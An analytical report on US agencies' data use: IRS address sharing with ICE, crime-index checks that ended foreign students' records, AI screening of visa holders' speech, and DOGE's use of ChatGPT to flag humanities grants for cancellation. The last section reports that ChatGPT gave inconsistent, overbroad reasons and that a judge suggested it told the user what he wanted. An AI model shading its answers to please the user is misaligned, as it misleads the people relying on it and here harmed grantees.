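Most Americans file their taxes under a Social Security number. People who cannot get one, including many immigrants without legal status, can apply to the IRS for an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN). Filing lets them claim refunds, and a record of paying taxes can support a later application for a green card.

Brookings, a think tank, reports that about 3.8 million tax returns for 2022 included at least one Individual Taxpayer Identification Number. After credits, the filers reported income tax of $14.4 billion, plus another $6.5 billion for Social Security and Medicare, or about $5,500 per return in total. Some of these filers have legal status.

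Immigrants without legal status pay far more than this in total, because employers withhold tax from their wages whether or not the workers file returns. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, estimated that they paid $66 billion in federal taxes in 2023, about two-thirds of it in payroll taxes (summarized in Bramwell (2025), *IRS Could Lose Billions in Revenue*). The payroll taxes help fund Social Security and Medicare, which most of these workers will never be eligible for.

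### What section 6103 allows

Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list". Section 6103 of the tax code forbids officials from disclosing returns, or information about them, unless an exception applies. It is a strict form of purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another.

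The exception ICE used, section 6103(i)(2), covers investigations of crimes unrelated to tax. *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, sets out its conditions. The requesting agency must ask in writing and supply the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the law under which it is investigating, and the reason the information is relevant. The IRS may share the information only with officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case, and they may use it only for that case.

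This exception does not cover deportation, which is a civil matter. But failing to leave within 90 days of a removal order is a crime, and the agencies' agreement relied mainly on that crime.

An agency therefore has to supply an address when it requests one from the IRS. An investigator may have an old address, for example, and need the current one. The requirement also means the IRS can disclose addresses only for people the other agency has already identified.

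Until 2025 the IRS told its staff to reject requests that asked only for addresses. In 1982 the Treasury's general counsel warned about giving taxpayers' addresses to the Selective Service System, which registers men for a possible military draft. He expected the publicity to make people less willing to give the IRS information, according to a memo quoted in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

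### From three requests to 47,289 addresses

In February 2025, ICE first asked the IRS for the addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet data of about 700,000 people with deportation orders. The IRS refused after one of its officials found that the request did not meet the legal conditions.

On 7 April the secretaries of the Treasury, which includes the IRS, and of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, signed a memorandum of understanding. It largely repeated the conditions in the statute, and the IRS promised to return any request that did not meet them. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, resigned in protest.

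In mid-June ICE asked for data on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million people. When the IRS asked for the missing details, an ICE official replied that the main goal was "to enrich" ICE's data with the most recent addresses. The IRS refused again. The request had not come from the head of ICE, did not properly identify the investigators, gave no specific reasons, and included no promise to use the data only for criminal cases.

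ICE asked again on 27 June, this time for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The official who had handled the June refusal told staff not to send anything without his approval. Treasury officials then told the staff to get approval from somebody else, who gave it the same day. On 7 August the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses.

The IRS's reviewers raised the right objection before the agency shared any data. No one had done this for the families in HMRC's checks. Officials with authority over the IRS knew about the objection and bypassed it, so better communication between the two agencies would not have changed the outcome.

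### How the match worked

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes how the IRS matched ICE's requests to taxpayers. ICE sent a file with fields for each person's name, Social Security number and address. Most matches came from a method in which the IRS looked for a taxpayer with the same first name, last name and Social Security number. If it found one, it returned the last address it had for that taxpayer, without comparing it with ICE's. The address field in ICE's file only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postal code.

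The IRS matched ICE's file against its own records under a fixed rule, without using AI. It returned 47,289 addresses, covering only 3.7 percent of the people in the file, presumably because it had no record for many of them under the name and number ICE supplied. Of those addresses, 42,695 came from matching names and numbers.

In February 2026 Dottie Romo, the IRS's chief risk and control officer, admitted in a sworn declaration that some of ICE's address fields contained entries such as "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name. She estimated that these visibly defective entries affected less than 5 percent of the disclosures, or fewer than about 2,400 people. The judge in the case, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, counted every case in which the IRS had matched by number without checking the address, and wrote that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times".

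Neither figure measures the rate of false positives, meaning addresses of people ICE was not looking for. Requiring both the name and the number to match should keep these errors fairly rare if ICE has the right number, but names alone do not reliably identify people. Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026) reports that Judge Indira Talwani, in a separate case in Boston, noted that nearly half of Korean Americans share one of three surnames. Tax Policy Center's *Linking Tax And ICE Data May Hurt Many US Citizens* adds that the two agencies' files have few fields in common, and that staff cuts have left the IRS with few people to check doubtful matches.

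The IRS sent all the addresses to one ICE employee. ICE had told the IRS that the employee was personally and directly engaged in more than a million investigations. Spending one minute on each would take more than ten years of full-time work.

ICE's wish to enrich its data suggests that it wanted the addresses for a database rather than for agents working on particular cases. The plaintiffs in Washington also allege that the IRS hired a contractor to build a single database of taxpayer information, and that staff linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, asked for an "omnibus" agreement that would let other agencies cross-reference tax data. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that the IRS was building a system to share millions of taxpayers' data with ICE (story listed by Brookings, 2025). The government denies that it has a general policy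 of this kind. None of this establishes that ICE used machine learning on the 47,289 addresses.

### Fewer clients at the tax preparers

Most of the evidence on filing comes from businesses and charities that help immigrants with their returns. These counts appear in Axios, Reader Supported News, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026), 23ABC's *Tax Season 2026* (2026) and, for the earlier period, New Hampshire Public Radio (2017).

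| Place | What the preparers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wheaton, Maryland | Regular clients, 2026 | down about 15%, or 550 people |
| Maryland and Virginia | Clients of another firm, 2026 | 30–40% did not file |
| Delano and McFarland, California | Clients of one preparer, 2026 | down about a third |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | ITIN filers, 2025 | down 25%, to just over 100 |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | New ITIN applications, 2025 | down about 75%, to 35 |
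| San Francisco Bay Area | ITIN filers, 2017 | down about 20% |

A legal clinic run by the Center for Taxpayer Rights, the lead plaintiff in Washington, represented ITIN holders in 14 cases one year and only one case the next.

These numbers all point in the same direction, but they are small, and journalists or plaintiffs chose most of them. A preparer who had kept all her clients would not have made the news. Some of the missing clients may also have filed on their own or used another preparer.

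Official data do not show whether fewer people filed with ITINs, because the published counts cover all filers. *Fewer Returns, Bigger Refunds* (2026) reports that by 10 April 2026 the IRS had received 2.8 percent fewer individual returns than a year earlier. The gap later shrank to 0.3 percent, with 140.2 million returns against 140.6 million, according to Drake Software's *What are IRS Statistics Telling Us?*. If a quarter of the 3.8 million ITIN returns had disappeared, the total would have fallen by 950,000, or 0.7 percent, and a modest rise in other people's returns could have hidden more than half of that drop. A separate count of ITIN returns would be far more useful.

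### Other reasons not to file

Even that count would not isolate the effect of data sharing. ICE made nearly 20,000 arrests in Washington, Maryland and Virginia between the start of President Trump's second term and early March 2026, nearly five times as many as in the last full year of the Biden administration. María José Solís, the Wheaton preparer, said some of her missing clients had been deported and others had left the region or the country. She would have lost these clients even if the IRS had not shared data with ICE.

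Congress also changed the child tax credit. Families used to qualify if the child was a citizen, but now at least one parent must have a Social Security number. Many ITIN filers therefore lost the refund that had made filing worthwhile. The owner of the firm in Maryland and Virginia blamed both the lost credit and the news about the IRS and ICE.

Timing helps a little to separate the effect of data sharing from that of a general fear of deportation. The agencies signed their agreement eight days before the 2025 filing deadline, so it can explain only part of New Bedford's decline that year, although newspapers had been reporting ICE's request since late February. The charity there says its waiting list began to shrink as soon as Trump returned to office. The Bay Area's 20 percent decline came in 2017, when the IRS was still publicly saying it had no authority to share tax data with ICE, so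 general fear can evidently produce a drop of this size without any data sharing.

The IRS could learn more about whether data sharing reduced tax filing by looking at ITIN filers without children, who had no child tax credit to lose. It could compare their filing rates in places with many ICE arrests and places with few. If filing fell sharply even where arrests were rare, data sharing would be a more likely cause.

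### The Yale forecast

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost is $147 billion to $479 billion in lost federal revenue over ten years. The Yale Budget Lab published this forecast on 8 April 2025, one day after the agreement and four months before the IRS disclosed any addresses, so it could not have measured anyone's response.

The lab considered that revenue might fall if immigrants stopped filing returns or moved to jobs where the employer pays cash and withholds no tax. It built high and low scenarios for these responses, then halved both because it assumed that not everyone would react. The midpoint of the two halved scenarios is $313 billion.

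The midpoint assumes that half of the expected response happens. If a quarter happened instead, the midpoint would fall to about $157 billion, and if three-quarters happened, it would rise to $470 billion. Changing this one assumption therefore moves the midpoint across almost the whole published range. The lab itself warned that its high and low figures were not strict limits.

The forecast probably depends more on workers moving to cash jobs than on unfiled returns. It put the loss for fiscal year 2026 at $25 billion, more than the $20.9 billion in taxes reported on all ITIN returns for 2022. A worker whose employer withholds tax keeps paying it after he stops filing. He may even pay more because he gives up his refund, and Axios' *The fiscal hit from the IRS sharing immigration information* (2025) notes that revenue could therefore rise at first. The large losses come if he asks for cash,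 or if his employer decides that cash is safer for both of them. Counts of tax preparers' clients are weak evidence of how often that happens.

News reports have also attributed the range to different causes. According to Bramwell, the lab was estimating the effect of the agreement. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer gave the same range as the combined cost of lower migration, more deportations and immigrants' withdrawal from the formal economy. Adding a separate estimate for deportations to the Inquirer's figure would count some of the loss twice.

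The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a nonprofit research group, used a simpler method. It estimated that immigrants without legal status pay about $57 billion a year in federal, state and local taxes that they could plausibly avoid, and that they pay about 60 percent of what they owe. If compliance fell to 30 percent, governments would lose half of the $57 billion, or more than $28 billion a year. NBC Miami reports that the group put the loss from a 10 percent fall in filers at $9.5 billion, but that sum fits a fall of ten percentage points, from 60 to 50 percent, which would mean losing a sixth of the filers. These calculations show what a given drop in compliance would cost, but they don't predict how large the drop will be.

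### Fear among people who are not on the list

The IRS disclosed roughly one address for every 80 ITIN returns, and the people in ICE's June request were supposed to have removal orders already. But an immigrant deciding whether to file does not know whether ICE has asked about her or what it will request next year, and even a small perceived risk could deter her. Suppose she expects an $800 refund and thinks deportation would cost her family $100,000. Leaving aside the legal risk of not filing, she is better off not filing if she believes that filing raises her chance of deportation by more than 0.8 percentage points.

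The outside cost here differs from the one in the threshold model, where each intervention adds its own e. People respond to the news that the IRS has shared addresses, so much of the damage may come with the first disclosure. Each address shared after that does less harm to the IRS, because the filers who were most afraid have already stopped filing. An administration that looks only at the next disclosure may then conclude, correctly, that it will do little harm.

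Immigrants' fear of filing taxes is also hard to reverse. A court had blocked further data sharing since November 2025, yet tax preparers still lost clients in the 2026 season. News coverage could be hard for families to follow. In February 2026 Axios wrote that the IRS had shared data despite two court rulings, but that disclosure took place before either ruling. Tara Watson, a senior fellow at Brookings, expects fewer immigrants to file for many years, even under a government with different immigration policies.

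### The government's case

The administration argues that agencies of one government should not hide useful information from each other. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security said the government was finally "sharing information across the federal government to solve problems", and a 2025 executive order against information silos directed agencies to share information more widely.

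There is a reasonable argument for using tax records in immigration enforcement. Congress wrote an exception to tax confidentiality for criminal investigations. A person who stays after a final removal order has usually had a chance to contest it. A current address saves agents time and may keep them from going to the wrong home. The administration can also argue that voters elected it to deport more people, and that elected officials, not IRS staff, should choose between arrests and tax revenue.

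But Congress made part of that choice when it attached conditions to the exception, and the agencies did not follow them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the IRS did not give a reasoned explanation for dropping its old policy or consider the people who had relied on it. The administration may believe that the arrests are worth the lost revenue, but that view is harder to take seriously because it has not published an estimate of either.

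### Three lawsuits

The court rulings appear to conflict, mainly because the plaintiffs challenged different things.

| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos* (Washington) | The agreement itself | Appeals court refused to block it, February 2026 |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights* (Washington) | The way the IRS carried it out | Appeals court upheld the block, September 2026 |
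| *Community Economic Development Center* (Boston) | Sharing by the IRS and use by ICE | Block on ICE's use in place; appeal heard in October 2026 |

In the first case, Edwards rejected the IRS's old view that it could never disclose an address alone. The statute protects information that taxpayers supply about themselves, but for this exception, a taxpayer's identity, including the address, does not count as such information. Edwards concluded that the IRS must hand over an address when it receives a valid request, but he did not decide whether ICE's actual requests were valid.

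In September, the same appeals court ruled that the IRS's matching procedure was probably unlawful, because it did not require ICE to provide a real address and did not limit disclosure to people working on the criminal cases. The judges could review the procedure partly because it had departed from the terms of the agreement. The government complained that the block would hinder law enforcement, which the judges called "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, 2026). They also warned that officials who willfully and unlawfully disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences" (Bramwell, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, 2026).

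Neither ruling could take back the addresses ICE already had, so in February 2026 Talwani, the judge in the Boston case, barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using them. Shaw (2026) reports that the government argues the law authorizes the sharing and the community groups have no standing to sue. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested at the 7 October hearing that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns.

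The IRS can still give ICE addresses if it meets every condition in the statute and notifies the court in advance, under seal if necessary. ICE has to supply an address for each person and name an official who is actually working on the case. ICE staff must therefore spend time on each person before asking the IRS about them, which restores some of the work that the automated match had removed.

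## US student visa checks: security against liberty

When ICE asked for tax records, some IRS officials objected because they had to follow a confidentiality law and protect the tax system. No agency played a similar role for foreign students. In spring 2025, ICE and the State Department together ended thousands of students' immigration records because of past contact with the police, in many cases for traffic offenses or charges that did not lead to a conviction.

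The State Department issues visas, which let people travel to the United States and ask to enter. After entering, a student keeps legal status by continuing to study and following certain rules, even if the visa expires. ICE tracks foreign students in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), a database the government created after the September 11 attacks. Universities rely on SEVIS to know whether a student may study or work.

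### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

ICE staff called their project the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative", although nobody had put it in writing. Many of the details emerged on 29 April 2025, at a hearing in the case of Akshar Patel, a student. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records Judge Ana Reyes questioning Andre Watson, the head of ICE's National Security Division.

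Watson said the leadership of Homeland Security instructed ICE to run the names of all foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's index of police records. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran the names in two to three weeks. Watson had not seen a check of students on this scale in more than four years in his job.

| Stage | Students |
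|---|---|
| Names ICE ran through the index | just under 1.3 million |
| First matches | over 16,000 |
| Matches left after a first cut | 13,900 |
| Names ICE sent to the State Department | just over 6,400 |
| Valid visas the State Department revoked | over 3,000 |

This was data matching followed by manual review. Watson described batch searches and spreadsheets, not machine learning. His staff discarded about 60 percent of the first matches, partly because some index entries belonged to a different person with the same name. A later quality check found 23 more mistaken identities. If all 23 were among the 6,400, ICE identified the right person in more than 99 percent of those cases.

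### What an index entry proves

A correct match shows only that a student is in the index. Watson agreed that the index includes people who were arrested but not convicted, people ticketed for reckless driving, and missing persons. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* also lists crime victims' dealings with the police among the index's records.

Patel was in the index because police in Texas had stopped him for speeding and cited him for reckless driving. The case was dismissed after he met the terms of an agreement. Patel said that he had told government agencies about the ticket at least twice when applying to stay in the country, and that they had not objected. ICE's file on him included the words "case dismissed". He was about to finish a degree in information systems when ICE ended his record.

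ICE entered failure to maintain status as the reason in SEVIS. The government's lawyer, Johnny Walker, conceded in court that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout and that the reason selected was "not necessarily the right" one. Walker said he had no firsthand information, but his best guess was that somebody had picked it from a menu because it came with a box for the police record.

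An index entry is poor evidence that a student has lost status, because status depends mostly on whether the student is still studying. One of the lawsuits listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a federal rule that treats students as maintaining status while they make normal progress in their course. A dismissed speeding case does not affect that progress, and it is also weak evidence of danger. A conviction for assault or drunk driving would be much better evidence. Watson said his staff had sorted the matches by charge and outcome, so ICE could have told these cases apart and removed the dismissed ones with little extra work.

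### How each agency relied on the other

On 1 April at 4:58 p.m., Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students, including Patel, for "review and any action deemed appropriate". The State Department replied at 3:35 the next afternoon. It had run the names against its own systems and divided them into students with valid visas and students without. It asked ICE how to prioritize revoking the valid visas. The other students had no visa to revoke, so it asked ICE to end their SEVIS records instead.

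Patel was in the second group. He had last entered the US on a tourist visa, lawfully changed to student status, and let the visa expire, as the rules allow. He had no valid visa for the State Department to cancel, so the department asked ICE to cancel something else.

Fifteen minutes after the reply, an ICE division chief told staff to terminate everyone on the list. The State Department had not asked ICE to do this to the students with valid visas. Watson did not know what the State Department's review had involved, but he knew all 6,400 names had come back. AIP notes that it is still unclear whether a case-by-case review at either agency spared anyone.

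A second check adds protection only if it can catch the first one's mistakes. ICE could treat its list as leads for the State Department to judge, while the State Department could assume ICE had already found something wrong with each student. In the emails about Patel's list, the State Department checked whether each student had a visa, but nobody asked whether the student had done anything serious.

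### The effect on students and the return of the records

Watson told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that terminating a record was a "red flag", meant to prompt a check on whether the student was still following the rules. Reyes replied that ICE could have written to the universities instead. NPR's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* reports, however, that Homeland Security told students on its public website that those with terminated records could no longer work and had to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately.

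Because of ICE's project, the Florida Department of Revenue lost an employee, a graduate who had to resign from his first job. Police had once charged him with failing to yield to an officer, but the case was quickly dropped after he explained to a judge that he had been looking for a safe place to pull over.

By the hearing, students had filed about 60 lawsuits. Brad Banias, one of Patel's lawyers, represented about 125 students and said none had received notice. On 18 April, a federal judge in Georgia ordered the government to restore the records of the students suing in her court, finding that the terminations probably broke federal regulations. A week later, the Justice Department announced that ICE would reactivate the records of students who had sued and others in the same position.

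The courts got results much faster here than in Robodebt, largely because the students sued publicly in many courts within weeks. Reyes avoided ruling on the whole policy. She told the two sides to agree on terms for Patel, and warned the government several times that it did not want her to write a decision.

Under a new policy issued on 26 April, ICE may end a student's record as soon as it confirms that the State Department has revoked the student's visa. The policy would not have covered Patel, who had no visa, but it makes revocation more serious for students who have one. According to NPR, students with revoked visas could previously stay and finish their courses, but could not return if they left the country.

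The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. On 22 May a federal judge issued a nationwide injunction that stopped the government from undoing the reactivations or trying to deport the students involved. AIP reported in March 2026 that the mass terminations had not resumed. That month another judge refused to dismiss most of a suit by a universities' alliance. She found that the government could not end the case by restoring records in response to a "torrent of lawsuits".

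### What is known about AI and students' speech

The State Department also reportedly uses AI to review what students say online. This program is separate from the police matches, and there is much less evidence for it. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (March 2025) cited unnamed senior officials who said an effort called "Catch and Revoke" would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The reviews were meant to find people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups.

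Three labor unions have sued over the program. The United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for disfavored opinions among all visa holders. Its statement about tens of thousands of student accounts quotes Axios, so it does not independently confirm the Axios report. The complaint also cites ICE purchasing records. These show that the agency wanted tools for searching online data, but they do not show whom those tools flagged. In spring 2026 the unions were still arguing that they had standing to sue.

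*Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025) quotes an official cable titled "Catch and Revoke", which tells consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's law enforcement systems and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they catch misusing it. Officers could do that without AI, by reading ordinary police alerts. The unions cite other cables that require officers to check the social media accounts of student visa applicants, which also doesn't require AI.

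Officials therefore seem to have planned to use AI, and they probably did. But this evidence does not show which software they used, how often it misclassified criticism of Israel as support for Hamas, or whether its output led to any particular revocation. EFF, a digital rights group, also says the program's full scope is unclear.

### AAUP v. Rubio

Much more is known about how officials selected campus protesters, because the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and a group of Middle East scholars took the government to trial. William Young, a federal judge in Boston, heard 15 witnesses over nine days in July 2025.

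Homeland Security's leaders had told Peter Hatch, who ran ICE's intelligence office, to review more than 5,000 people listed by Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. To get through the list quickly, he moved analysts off counterterrorism, counterintelligence, cyber and trade work. The project therefore detracted from security too, although Young took no position on ICE's priorities.

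The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the names. Nobody had defined "supporting terrorist organizations" for them. Hatch testified that an analyst looks for indicators and "does not make the judgment" on whether someone supports terrorism. The reports went to Watson's division, which could refer a case to John Armstrong, the senior consular official at the State Department. The same two offices handled the police matches, and in both processes Watson's division collected warning signs and left Armstrong's office to decide what they meant.

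One report concerned Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident married to a US citizen. It listed no criminal history, and its sources included a Canary Mission article about his part in the protests at Columbia University.

In September 2025 Young ruled that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. He found that the secretaries of state and homeland security had deliberately coordinated their departments' actions to chill the speech of the associations' noncitizen members. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* reports that he found the officials had targeted a handful of people for speaking out, but did not find a policy of removing everyone with pro-Palestinian views.

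In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge any harm to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part. Both sides have finished their appeal briefs and are waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page kept by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

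A second court went further in August 2026. *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports the decision by Judge Noël Wise. She also struck down the legal provisions that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had used, according to the free speech group FIRE.

### The government's reasons and the revocations since

Armstrong gave the security argument at Young's trial: "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." He also mentioned the Boston bombing and a firebomb attack in Colorado. Rubio argues that a visa is permission to visit, and that the government may withdraw it for conduct that would have led to a refusal. He said on a podcast that a student who commits a crime should automatically lose the visa.

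Rubio's argument is strongest for serious crimes. Congress lets the State Department revoke a visa at its discretion at any time, and few people would object if it did so after a conviction for assault. The argument does not apply to Patel, who had no conviction and no visa. Armstrong's examples are all attacks that screening might have missed, and an agency gets far more blame for missing an attack than when a student loses a semester over a dismissed ticket.

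The State Department has since set a very low threshold for revoking visas. BUILA's *Trump administration has revoked 8,000 student visas* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the department revokes a visa "any time there is an indication of a potential ineligibility". By August 2025 it had revoked about 6,000 student visas, and BBC's *US revokes 6,000 student visas, State Department says* (2025) reports that it attributed about 4,000 of these to lawbreaking and 200 to 300 to "terrorism". The 4,000 probably include the roughly 3,000 revocations from ICE's list. If so, most of the "lawbreakers" were identified by a match that also caught people whose charges had been dismissed.

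The student total passed 8,000 by January 2026, more than double the 2024 number, according to Fox News' *Trump administration revokes record 85,000 visas in sweeping immigration crackdown*. AIP could not determine whether the newer cases are still based on simple matches with the crime index.

Later totals are much larger but cover visas of every kind. EconoTimes' *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return Top 300,000* (2026) reports that the department counted more than 175,000 revocations by August 2026 and more than 300,000 by 20 October. Between those dates, the government was preparing to revoke up to 200,000 business and tourist visas held by asylum seekers, so the increase is weak evidence about student visas.

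### Goals that no agency has to defend

Universities had the most obvious reason to object, but they are not federal agencies. The Department of Education is a federal agency, but it had joined a task force reviewing universities' grants and contracts over their handling of antisemitism. The State Department runs educational exchanges itself, so, like HMRC with Child Benefit, it was responsible for both goals and worked harder on one.

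Foreign students also bring money into the country, and no agency in this case had to account for losing it. Suppose each student spends $40,000 a year on tuition and living costs. If a tenth of the 6,400 students on ICE's list left a year early, the country would lose about $26 million. If fear kept away 1 percent of 1.3 million foreign students, the loss would be $520 million a year. The larger loss may come from people who were never on the list, as with immigrants who stop filing tax returns.

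No department exists to protect freedom of speech or fair procedure. Agencies have internal offices for privacy and civil rights, but these do not run the programs they review. In 2021 the secretary of homeland security ordered in a memo that a noncitizen's use of free speech rights should "never be a factor" in enforcement. Such a memo protects students only as long as later secretaries keep it.

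The police matches still fit the threshold model fairly well. ICE found an easy way to act on weak evidence, which harmed students, universities and employers. The speech cases do not fit, because the model treats harm to others as a side effect, and Young found that officials intended to silence people. A better estimate of that harm would not have restrained them. A cap on the number of cases would not have worked either, because arresting a few well-known protesters can frighten thousands of others.

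Liberty also does not fit the picture of one agency bargaining against another. The White House held 12 to 20 meetings, mostly in March 2025, that dealt partly with student visas. The participants Young names came from the White House, Homeland Security, and the State and Defense Departments, so people with authority over both agencies were involved from early on. Nobody at the meetings had a mandate to speak for the students.

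The students' defenders were unions, professors and the students themselves, all outside the federal government. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have also filed a brief supporting the professors in the appeal. Courts can treat a right as a limit that an agency may not cross, whatever it would gain, which protects the right more firmly than representation in a negotiation would. But a court can act only if someone can show an injury. Patel could point to a terminated record, but a student who deletes her posts and stays home from a protest has no government decision to challenge.

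## A language model used to cancel humanities grants

In spring 2025, DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to cancel at another agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities. In the earlier cases, agencies ran their own programs, even when they needed another agency's data. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, and in May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how DOGE chose the grants.

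### Two conflicting mandates

Congress created the endowment in 1965 to support research, teaching, museums and archives in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Outside experts review each application first, followed by the endowment's staff and then a council that includes 26 private citizens. The chair makes the final decision and has followed the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time. The law tells the endowment to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including minority and tribal cultures. The endowment must also give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

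President Trump created DOGE by executive order in January 2025, without an act of Congress. In another order that month, he told agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad term for efforts to include groups that have historically faced exclusion. In February, he ordered agency heads to review their grants with DOGE's advice and, where the law allowed, to end or change them to cut spending or advance his policies. Under these orders, the agency heads still made the decisions.

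The president's orders therefore treated as a reason to cut some of the same subjects that Congress had told the endowment to support.

### From grant descriptions to a cancellation list

The endowment's staff did the first review themselves. They went through the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants the endowment might terminate.

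On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million unspent, money he presumed the government could claw back.

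Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the endowment's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters. His spreadsheet covers about 1,160 descriptions.

Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Without a definition, nobody can calculate a rate of false positives. Because of the words "at all", any connection to DEI was enough for a yes. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or the expert reviews.

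One flagged grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. ChatGPT's reason was that the film explored an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights", which at least fits a broad idea of DEI. Another grant would have paid the Boston Symphony Orchestra to digitize deteriorating tapes of its Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT flagged it too, on the grounds that preserving historical recordings promotes DEI "by sharing valuable cultural heritage", a reason that would apply to almost anything the endowment funds.

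ChatGPT's answers were also inconsistent. It flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but not a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. Its stated reason for not flagging the second was that the project "focuses on veterans", which was just as true of the first.

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have given Fox reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that he wanted them. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers. Rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and without "at all" would show how many answers change.

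Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into spreadsheets that also contained the staff's ratings, and used those spreadsheets to prepare the final lists. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be on the list of grants to keep.

### What the endowment could change

The endowment's staff supplied the descriptions and the first ratings, but they had no say in the final list. The endowment's chief information officer, who had helped compile the staff's spreadsheet, later told a grantee that he had not realized the cancellation was happening.

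McDonald at least saw the list beforehand. On 31 March, Fox told him that DOGE was getting "pressure from the top" and would prefer that he "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. The president's orders set the general direction, but two junior employees seem to have decided how far to go in carrying them out.

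The next day, McDonald wrote that DOGE should let any project continue if the reason on the spreadsheet made clear that the project had no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They had not told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some of the reasons made no sense.

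Fox sent most of the termination notices on 2 April, from an email address outside the endowment and with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version said that the endowment was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". That version did not mention DEI or give ChatGPT's reason, so the orchestra could not point out that its tapes had nothing to do with DEI.

The law gave authority over grants to the chair and none to DOGE, so McDonald could have refused to let DOGE use his name. But he was only acting chairman, and Fox's message implied that DOGE would go ahead with or without him. The administration has since nominated him to chair the endowment, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued (ACLS, 2026).

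### How much the model mattered

ChatGPT probably had little effect on the number of grants DOGE cancelled.

| | Grants from the Biden years |
|---|---|
| On DOGE's lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Marked as DEI | 1,057 |
| Not marked as DEI | about 420 |
| Spared | about 40 |

DOGE cancelled about 97 percent of these grants. A DEI mark from ChatGPT was enough to cancel a grant, but about 420 of the cancelled grants had no such mark. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. Adam Wolfson, a longtime official who has twice served as acting chairman, said Fox and Cavanaugh made clear that they also wanted to end grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. About 40 grants survived, mostly for archival projects such as editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

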